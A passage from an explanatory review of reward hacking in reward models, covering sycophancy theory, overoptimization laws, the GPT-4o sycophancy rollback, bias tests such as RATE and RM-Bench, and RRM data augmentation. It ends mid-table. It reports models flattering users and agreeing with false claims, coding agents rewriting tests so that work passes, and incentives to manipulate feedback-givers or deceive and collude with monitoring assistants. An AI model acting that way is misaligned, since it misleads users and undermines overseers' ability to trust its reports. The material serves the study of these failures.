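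where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. Their Theorem 4 assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators and that the reward model fits their preferences perfectly. The average reward for agreement then exceeds the average for correction if and only if $B$ is positive. Their proof shows that the gap between the two averages actually equals $B$. A one-point bonus thus corresponds to annotators who choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time in every such pair.

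$B$ can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 65% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 0.1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 58.5% of comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.13 because the near-certain losses have very negative log-odds.

Theorem 5 allows for a reward model that can't fit the preferences exactly. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, a $B$ above 0.22 still guarantees a higher average reward for agreement. A $B$ of that size would mean annotators prefer the agreeing reply about 56% of the time.

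$B$ can reasonably be called a bias when the user is wrong, but $B$ isn't the causal effect of agreement on the label. Replies that agree with the user may also differ from replies that correct the user in length, warmth or clarity, and $B$ includes the effects of these differences. Isolating the effect of agreement would require counterfactual pairs, where the two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user.

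The theorems about labels also don't cover misattribution. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can score each prompt-reply pair independently, so a preference for agreeing with valid claims can't spread to invalid ones. Theorems 1 and 2 would still apply if the preference did spread, because they don't depend on where the reward came from.

Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that matching a user's beliefs makes a reply more likely to be preferred as their main human evidence for a positive $B$. They suggest that annotators may want to be supportive, or may share the user's misconception and so prefer the reply that agrees with it. If annotators share the misconception, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies. They don't test this conjecture.

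### Measuring the reward for agreement

The experiments use factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and other question sets. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. In other prompts, the user disputes an answer the model has already given and asks, "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored the replies with open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supportive replies had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user disputed an earlier answer. It was similar across the reward models, so a larger reward model didn't solve the problem.

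The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so they had not learned a simple rule that agreement is good. Training a policy against them should make it less sycophantic on many questions.

Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by whether the reward model gave agreement or correction the higher average score, then applied best-of-N to new replies from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is a useful check that the scores carry over from one model's replies to another's. It is weaker evidence about optimization, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the replies.

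They also compared a fine-tuned model with a version trained further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), and found the PPO version more sycophantic. But the PPO version was an existing open-source model, not one they had trained on the rewards they measured, so the result fits the theory but doesn't test it closely.

The instructions used to generate the replies are the main weakness. An instruction to support the user is likely to change the tone as well as the answer, and a reward model may favour an encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts had no false claim to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. The experiments also used no annotators, so they don't test whether biased labels caused these models to reward agreement.

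### The smallest correction

A developer could remove the added sycophancy by abandoning the learned reward, but that would also discard everything useful in it. Shapira and colleagues instead look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum, among those that agree with false claims no more often than the reference policy does. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one. Training produces it if developers subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false claim, where

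$$\lambda(x) = \max\!\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{1/\beta}$, so the penalty is 1 for any $\beta$. This penalty cancels the bonus and returns the rate of agreement to 20%. When scores vary within each group, the penalty can differ from the gap in average reward. In the case with a few excellent corrections, the gap is 0.7 but the penalty at $\beta = 2$ is 0.4. If optimization already lowers sycophancy, the penalty is zero.

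The correction changes only the balance between the two kinds of reply. If one reply correcting a false claim was twice as likely as another under the ordinary optimum, it remains twice as likely. The correction is minimal in this sense, but that doesn't directly show how useful the resulting replies are. The method also aims only to prevent an increase in agreement with false claims, so a reference policy that already agrees with them 20% of the time will still do so afterwards.

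Applying the penalty requires knowing which claims are false and which replies agree with them. Both are hard to identify when a user only hints at a view or a reply endorses it by omission. A separate penalty for every prompt would take considerable resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all of them. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on individual prompts.

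Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under Best-of-N by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. We don't yet know whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty. Any automatic detector of agreement is also a proxy, and a policy trained against it may exploit its mistakes.

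### Earlier work on length and overoptimization

Researchers saw the same pattern with length before this theory existed. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) attributed much of the reward gained in PPO training to longer replies.

The year before, Gao and colleagues had run their experiments with a gold reward model in place of human annotators. That model had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues summarized the rise and fall of the gold score with two formulas, one for Best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

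$$R_{\text{BoN}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $a$ reflects the gain from optimization, and $b$ reflects how quickly that gain shrinks as $d$ grows. Both $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Under Best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls below its starting point after $d = a/b$. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the result at N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimization.

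The decline shows that causal Goodhart can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to behave much like *regressional Goodhart*, in which a proxy equals the true reward plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of true reward. Under their assumptions about the noise, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

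*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall in true reward under continued optimization mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, where a relationship that held in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and give high scores to answers longer than any it has seen. The paper reports that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. A single artifact such as length can therefore lead the reward model to favor padding that adds nothing and, in extreme cases, padding that makes the answer worse.

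Gao and colleagues' results help explain why a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. With or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty just made training settle earlier, much like early stopping. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that a well-tuned penalty prevented hacking, since stopping early enough also avoids the decline in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

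More preference data improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data helped substantially. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one, though the experiment included only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues also considered collecting new labels as the policy changes. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and distances add up across rounds, dividing the same training into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. They did not test this prediction. As with any extra data, the new labels could correct a misattribution but not the annotators' own biases.

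Gao and colleagues point out that their setup omits another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and what people want. Biased labels are an example of this mismatch.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that, for DPO and similar methods, the reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well. Models that were smaller or had a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Adding a length correction did not stop overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues had found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset.

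### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known public case of sycophancy after a training update began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The release finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

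OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to April 29. OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

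Training pushes the policy toward agreeing with false claims only if agreement outweighs accuracy in the total reward. Suppose the main reward signal scores agreement with a false claim one point below a correction, and a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it one point above. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on the thumbs signal, correction is 0.4 points ahead. If the main signal's weight drops to 40%, agreement is 0.2 points ahead, and training pushes the policy toward agreement even though neither signal has changed.

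OpenAI's statements don't establish that this is what happened. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of several changes may have contributed. It published no measurements of the reward for agreement and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Users also give thumbs ratings to single replies rather than comparing pairs, although these ratings can be biased towards agreement in the same way. The incident is good evidence that a developer can make a model more sycophantic by accident and reasonable evidence that user feedback played a part, but weak evidence of how much that feedback mattered.

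OpenAI's checks before release show how such a change can go unnoticed. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A user trial is a poor safeguard against sycophancy because the users' approval may have the same bias as the feedback used in training.

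### Exploiting automatic tests

Reward hacking can also happen without labelled replies, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking in large models that such checks are objective but narrow. A model that guesses the right answer and invents the reasoning gets the same reward as one that solved the problem. A coding agent with enough access may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code.

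In these cases, the test either fails to measure something that matters or can be tampered with. No annotator's preference for length or agreement is involved, so removing artifacts from preference data would not fix the problem. Shapira and colleagues similarly treat a biased reward in such settings as a mistake in specifying the check.

The survey explains all these cases with one hypothesis, that any reward compresses a complicated goal into a simple score. Very different behaviours can therefore receive the same score, and optimization finds the easier ones. This covers both padded replies and rewritten tests, but it doesn't predict which artifact a given dataset will favour, as the narrower causal account of preference data does.

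### Influencing the person who gives feedback

A policy might also raise its reward by changing the person who judges it. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues study this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decisions and what it is trained to achieve. One of their examples is a recommender system trained to get likes. A user reads a post before deciding whether to like it, so the graph has a path from the system's behaviour through the user's mood and preferences to the feedback. Because the system can get better feedback by influencing the user's preferences, it has what they call an *instrumental control incentive* over those preferences.

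A policy can exploit an ordinary artifact without influencing people's judgments. When developers train a policy against a fixed reward model, nobody reads the new replies during training, so the policy can't raise its score by changing anyone's mind. It can do so when its replies go to people whose reactions feed back into training, as can happen with user ratings.

One proposed safeguard is to give the person an AI assistant that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. Ward and colleagues argue that this may make manipulation harder but doesn't remove the incentive, because the person's preferences still affect the feedback. The system also gains an incentive to deceive the assistant, and the two might collude. Examining the system's internal workings has a similar limitation, since the system could gain by making them misleading.

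Developers could instead penalize any change in the user's preferences compared with what would have happened without the system's influence, but this would also give the system a reason to stop the user from developing new interests. Ward and colleagues see more promise in *path-specific objectives*, which leave out any reward gained through the user's preferences. The method replaces the real action with a fixed baseline action when calculating effects along that path. The system then has no reason to change the user's preferences or to hold them in place. It may still change them by accident, so the method doesn't prevent echo chambers.

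An incentive in a diagram means that influencing the person would increase the reward, not that a system has learned to do it. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative. Calculating a path-specific objective also requires a causal model of how the system's actions affect users. They leave extending the objective to longer interactions and realistic systems for future work.

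## How can one test whether a reward model depends on an artifact?

The most direct test is to change one feature of a reply, keep the rest the same, and see how much the score changes. Checking whether longer replies get higher scores is easier but proves little, because longer replies may also be more accurate or more complete. A reward model that didn't depend on length would then still score them higher.

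A feature's correlation with reward and the effect of changing that feature can have opposite signs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. On RewardBench 2, it tended to score longer replies higher, with a rank correlation of 0.37. But when a language model rewrote correct maths answers at nearly three times the length, the reward model preferred the longer versions to a wrong answer only 56% of the time, compared with 81% for the originals. The two sets of replies are very different, so the model may treat length differently in each. Still, a developer who saw only the correlation might have penalised long replies and made the maths results worse.

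### The average effect of a feature

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity that such a test should measure. Let $W$ be 1 if a reply has the feature, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The naive method takes the average score of the replies that have the feature and subtracts the average score of those that lack it. The two groups of replies may differ in many ways besides length. The *average treatment effect* compares two versions of the same reply:

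$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $X$ is the prompt. The replies $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are identical except that only $Y(1)$ has the feature. This calculation doesn't use the preference labels, so it describes the reward model whether or not the annotators were biased.

The average can also cover only the replies that lack the feature, which gives the effect of adding it, or only those that have it, which gives the effect of removing it. The two effects can differ considerably. If a policy might learn to pad short replies, the effect of adding length is probably more relevant.

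### Rewriting twice

Nobody has both a longer and a shorter version of the same reply, so Reber and colleagues ask a language model, GPT-4o, to write the missing one by changing only the length. But GPT-4o also corrects typos, removes stray HTML tags, tidies the formatting and makes the tone slightly more formal. If the reward model scores tidy text higher, comparing the original with the rewrite will attribute some of the effect of tidiness to length.

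Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. For a reply that starts out short, the steps are:

1. GPT-4o makes the reply longer.
2. GPT-4o makes the longer version short again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the difference is the estimated effect of length for that reply.

The estimate does not depend on the original reply's score. A long reply goes through the same steps in the opposite order, and the estimate is the average difference over all replies.

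In one example, the response explains why shaking your limbs feels good after stretching. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the original at 0.113, a longer rewrite at 0.127, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite at 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length raises the score by 0.013, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that length lowers it by 0.011.

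The paper lists scores for eight more answers, picked at random from the same dataset. On average, the apparent effect of length is +0.014 with the naive method, +0.019 with a single rewrite and +0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the full results, which cover several leading reward models, also differ widely by method. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. They also found that a reward model designed to fix the length bias of an earlier one had improved less than it appeared to under the naive method, and might have started to penalize complexity.

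The side effects cancel under two assumptions. The first is that they add to the reward separately from the feature under test:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, w, z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi)$$

where $z$ stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it may change by accident, such as punctuation. The second assumption is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both rewrites. The expected value of $R_\xi$ is then the same for the long and the short version, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. What remains is $R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z)$, the effect of the feature.

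Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6, and its first and second rewrites both scored −5.6. Comparing the review with its first rewrite would wrongly attribute the 2-point loss from the typos to the opening vowel, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew worse as the number of typos rose, but RATE's stayed near zero. This case was favourable to RATE because GPT-4o tends to correct typos whichever way it is rewriting.

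The second assumption would fail if GPT-4o added headings whenever it lengthened a reply and removed them whenever it shortened one. The method also requires both rewrites to preserve the content. In one of the paper's examples, a summary of treatment options for anxiety scored 0.164. When told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o cut it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make that version more helpful, GPT-4o replaced it with a request for more details from the user, which scored 0.040. For this reply, RATE's estimate would be that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward, because the second rewrite didn't restore the missing information.

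A long reply may lose facts when GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens it again. RATE would then compare two replies that differ in length but contain much the same information. That is a reasonable test for padding. It might also partly explain why RATE's estimates for length are small, since Hu and colleagues had traced most of the effect of length on judges to information.

Both rewrites are in GPT-4o's style. Comparing their rewards cancels the effect of that style only if the reward model rewards length equally in GPT-4o's prose and in other writing. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard exists for a good rewrite, and recommend reading samples.

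### Comparing the reward model with people

A reward model that favours lists may have learned that people find them easier to read. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the same rewritten pairs to both people and models. They used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate one of five features in each reply: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. They used 100 prompts for each feature, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

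They report two measures. *Skew* is how often the model prefers the exaggerated version. *Miscalibration* is how often the model and the human majority choose differently. The two can differ, since the model and the human majority might each choose the longer reply in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs.

Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset, disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness. For both features, miscalibration (the rate of disagreement with the human majority) was above 50%, so choosing at random would have matched the majority about as well. With 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

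The result for structure was nearly the opposite. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list too. This is better evidence of how people judge formatting than the counts from Chatbot Arena, because the two versions were meant to have the same content. It also means a strong preference for lists isn't necessarily an error.

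People chose sycophantic replies about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose them about as often. The three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them about 75–85% of the time. The prompts expressed opinions, for example that modern art is lazy, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would endorse a false factual claim.

Some of the edits changed more than one thing. In the paper's example of added length, a sentence about exercise gains a recommended duration and a remark about cortisol, so the longer version also has more information and more jargon. A preference for it could reflect the length, the information or the jargon.

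Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Labellers preferred the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one reply had a list, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. This looks like misattribution, but different people labelled the training data, and they may have liked jargon more than the people in the experiment did.

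*RM-Bench* (2024) varies correctness and style independently to test whether a reward model still chooses the correct reply when the incorrect one has the more attractive style. Of nearly 40 reward models, even the best struggled to beat random guessing in such cases. A model could score near chance even if it recognizes the correct reply, because its preference for style may roughly cancel its preference for correctness. RM-Bench results also correlated strongly with policy performance, which is some reason to think that these failures matter in training.

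### Biases in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested more recent reward models in 2026. Three came from Skywork's second generation, including an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The others were the Allen Institute's Llama-based model and an older one built on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. In most of the tests, they used questions with known answers so that they could hold correctness fixed while changing another feature.

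To test for dependence on length, Fein and colleagues took school maths problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, of about 171 and 477 words. The DeBERTa model scored the shorter correct answer above the wrong one 49.5% of the time and the longer one above it 83.7% of the time, so it rewarded length but hardly rewarded correctness. The other four models scored the longer correct answer above the wrong one less often than the shorter one, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Another possible explanation is that the longer answers, which were rewrites by a small Llama model, were tedious enough to deserve a lower score than the shorter correct ones, though that would hardly justify scoring them below a wrong answer.

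One test for overconfidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Hedging a correct answer lowered its chance of beating a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The reward models also generally preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. On multiple-choice maths questions, the leading Skywork model preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time.

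To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. The models made this mistake 24% to 63% of the time. DeBERTa had the highest rate, but it also abandoned the correct answer 40% of the time when the user suggested it, so some of its apparent sycophancy was probably instability. The Allen Institute's model agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58%.

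They also report two biases that they describe as new for reward models. The first depends on the order in which a question lists its possible answers. DeBERTa did better when the correct answer came last, and the others tended to do better when it came first. The leading Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24 points between the two positions on maths questions, but by less than 4 points on three other sets.

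Reward models can also prefer the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each of 4,800 replies, compared it with the median of the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

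Fein and colleagues call this contamination of the reward. Their evidence for it is weaker than for the other biases because they did not hold quality fixed. Replies that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may be better, just as longer replies may be. The reward models also did not consistently favour their own base model. The smallest Skywork model, for example, had a correlation of −0.05 with the Qwen model it was built on.

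### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining. Before giving a score, a reward model represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, $h$. They average $h$ over long correct answers and over short correct answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

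$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the new representation has no component along $p$. If the output layer is linear with weights $w$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The factor $w^\top p$ is positive if verbosity raises the score and negative if it lowers it, so the same procedure can correct either bias.

The table shows how much accuracy changed when the correct answer was long or hedged instead of short and direct. For an unbiased model, the change for length would be near zero. A small drop for hedging is acceptable.

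| Reward model | Long, before | Long, after | Hedged, before | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |

DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46% on both kinds of correct answer, since removing a bias doesn't improve a model's maths. The hedging correction also weakened a correct preference. A reward model that can identify the right answer should score the direct version above the hedged one. Most of the models did so nearly always before the correction, but only 55% to 77% of the time afterwards.

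The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction left it at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues accept any loss clearly smaller than 5 points. That threshold is lenient, because about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The length correction also worked in Best-of-N with 64 samples. On open-ended prompts, the average correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Replies chosen after the correction had a length-controlled win rate above 50% against those chosen before it for four of the five reward models, and 46% for the Allen Institute's model. On maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

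Fein and colleagues compared their method with *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the overall relationship between length and reward and subtracts it from the scores. The calibration cut the correlation between length and reward across all the open-ended prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but left an average correlation of 0.12 among replies to the same prompt. Some prompts need longer replies than others, so removing the overall trend can leave or create a bias within a single prompt. The within-prompt correlation matters more for best-of-N, which compares replies to the same prompt.

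The correction was less reliable for the other biases. For answer order, it worked well on DeBERTa but often made little difference to the newer models. Fein and colleagues also tried to improve the match between stated confidence and correctness. Applying the correction at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading Skywork model, so the strength has to be chosen for each model.

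For sycophancy, the correction reduced agreement with correct users as well as with wrong ones. On one set of questions, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model favored answers that agreed with wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it favored agreeing with the user also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues found that a linear classifier using the reward model's representation separated long answers from short ones very well, but was often close to chance at separating agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. Removing a single direction can't help much if both kinds of agreement lie along it.

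### Features that nobody has listed

Each of these tests checks for a feature that a researcher has thought of. Fein and colleagues say that nobody had studied answer order in reward models before, although it was a well-known problem in language models. A reward model could pass every existing test for length, flattery and formatting and still depend on some other artifact.

Lu and colleagues' rewrites of preferred replies have the same limitation, since they cover only padding and flattery. Testing more features would help, but the tests would still use a fixed set of prompts and replies, called the *audit distribution*. A policy may later produce replies unlike any in that set. A formal proof shows that fixed test sets can't certify a correction. Reber and colleagues caution that the size of an effect on the reward doesn't directly show how a policy trained on that reward will behave.

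## Can changed training data break the link between artifact and label?

Changing the training data can make a reward model rely less on an artifact, but it may not eliminate that reliance, especially if the original labels stay in the data. The simplest change is to select pairs so that longer replies are preferred no more often than shorter ones. *A Long Way to Go* balanced pairs this way at each size of length difference. On one dataset, the resulting policy wrote shorter replies than the model it started from and did better in preference tests. On another, the reward still correlated strongly with length. Balancing also requires knowing which artifact to balance.

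Newer methods add pairs instead of selecting them. To see how they differ, suppose an annotator for the Canberra question preferred the padded reply to the single word "Canberra", although the user had asked for just the name.

### Adding replies from other prompts

In RRM, Liu and colleagues borrow replies from other prompts in the same dataset. If the dataset also contains a pair of soup recipes and a pair of cover letters, there are six replies to compare under the Canberra prompt. They make 15 pairs, which RRM labels as follows:

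- In the original pair, the padded reply beats "Canberra", as the annotator chose.
- In 8 pairs, one reply is about Canberra and the other is a recipe or a letter. The reply about Canberra wins.
- In 6 pairs, both replies are recipes or letters. They tie.

The reply "Canberra" lost the original comparison but wins four of the new ones, each against a longer reply. A reward model that always preferred the longer reply would get all four wrong. *A Long Way to Go* earlier tried a simpler version, in which a prompt's losing reply is labeled better than a random reply to another prompt, and found in preliminary experiments that this reduced the correlation with length.

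Most of the added pairs are too easy for the model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on half of them. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted win probability differed from the assigned probability (0.5 for a tie) by at least 0.2. Adding the kept pairs expanded the training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Their reward model reads both replies together and predicts which will win, so it can learn a tie as a 50% chance.

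Each reward model was built on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and then used to train a policy with DPO. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 80.61% | 84.15% |
| Policy's MT-Bench score | 7.27 | 8.31 |
| Policy's length-controlled win rate | 33.46% | 52.49% |
| Policy's raw win rate | 41.07% | 43.31% |
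| Average reply length in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The raw win rate rose by only about 2 points, so most of the 19-point gain in the length-controlled win rate comes from winning about as often with replies that are 29% shorter. That is an improvement for users, but it is mainly evidence about length. ODIN, which targets only length, reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.29% and a slightly higher MT-Bench score of 8.39.

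The ties seem to have contributed little. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 51.73% and the MT-Bench score was 8.44. This is surprising, since the ties are the only added pairs that directly train the reward model to ignore differences in style.

### Why the original pairs still carry the correlation

Liu and colleagues claim in their Proposition 3.2 that training on the enlarged dataset leaves no arrow from the artifact to the label. Their proof says that such an arrow would contradict the labels on the added pairs. But none of the added pairs compares two on-topic replies. Consider a reward model that gives the score

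$$r(x,y) = t(x,y)\,\big(10 + \ell(y)\big)$$

where $t(x,y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ is on topic for prompt $x$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\ell(y)$ is the length of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1. An on-topic reply beats an off-topic one by at least 10 points, a predicted win rate above 99.99%. Two off-topic replies both score 0, so they tie. Between two on-topic replies, the longer one scores higher, by up to a point.

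This reward model fits all the added pairs almost perfectly and still rewards padding. A policy's replies are normally all on topic, so the length bonus would affect policy training as it did before. The enlarged dataset has a better balance of long and short winners, but only because the added pairs dilute the original ones, in which the longer reply still wins about 60% of the time.

A simpler reward model might be unable to treat length differently in on-topic and off-topic replies. The ties would then reduce the length bias but not remove it. If length is the only feature and the longer reply wins 60% of the original pairs, the best weight on being longer is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Adding one tie for every original pair lowers the average target to 55% and the weight to 0.20.

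Real training may fall anywhere between these cases. When Liu and colleagues used Best-of-N with 64 samples, the ordinary reward model picked replies averaging 2,992 characters and RRM picked replies averaging 1,770. These samples all answered the same prompts, so RRM's preference for length must have fallen among on-topic replies too, which means RRM had not learned the formula above.

However, the reduction didn't carry over to a different training set. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trained RRM on UltraFeedback, and the resulting policy wrote slightly longer replies than the one trained on an ordinary reward model (3,774 characters against 3,572). The paper also tested the reward models on RewardBench comparisons in which the correct reply was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. RRM chose correctly 68.6% of the time, only about 3 percentage points more than the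 ordinary model.

### Sycophancy and refusals

RRM's added pairs help even less with sycophancy. Suppose a user says they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and one reply agrees while the other corrects them. If the annotator preferred the agreeing reply, RRM keeps that label. The added pairs rank both replies above the off-topic soup recipe because both are on topic, but no added pair compares agreement with correction.

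The ties don't help either, because an unrelated reply, such as a soup recipe, neither agrees nor disagrees with the user about Australia. RRM may weaken a preference for flattering stock phrases, since it made the reward model less sensitive to the planted "Sure, here is the response:" and, in a further test by Liu and colleagues, to an added emoji. But it doesn't change the labels on pairs where one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them, so it can't lower Shapira and colleagues' measure of annotators' bias towards agreement.

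The rules can also mislabel refusals. Suppose the dataset contains two harmful requests, one answered with instructions and the other with "I can't help with that". Under the first request, RRM marks the instructions as better than the refusal taken from the second, although the refusal would suit either request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can turn an unsafe reply into a winner or label a safe and an unsafe reply as a tie. They suggest filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model.

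### Reproductions of RRM

The effect on safety has varied widely between studies. Lu and colleagues reproduced RRM as a comparison for CARP, using a Bradley-Terry reward model. Because such a model scores each reply separately and has no outcome for a tie, they penalized the squared difference between the two scores instead. They trained on 70,000 of the original 700,000 pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trained both types of model on UltraFeedback. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the ordinary reward model and then for RRM. All the models are based on Gemma-2-9b-it.

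| Study and type of reward model | Reasoning | Safety | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | 94.58% → 90.62% | 78.54% → 83.90% | 80.61% → 84.15% |
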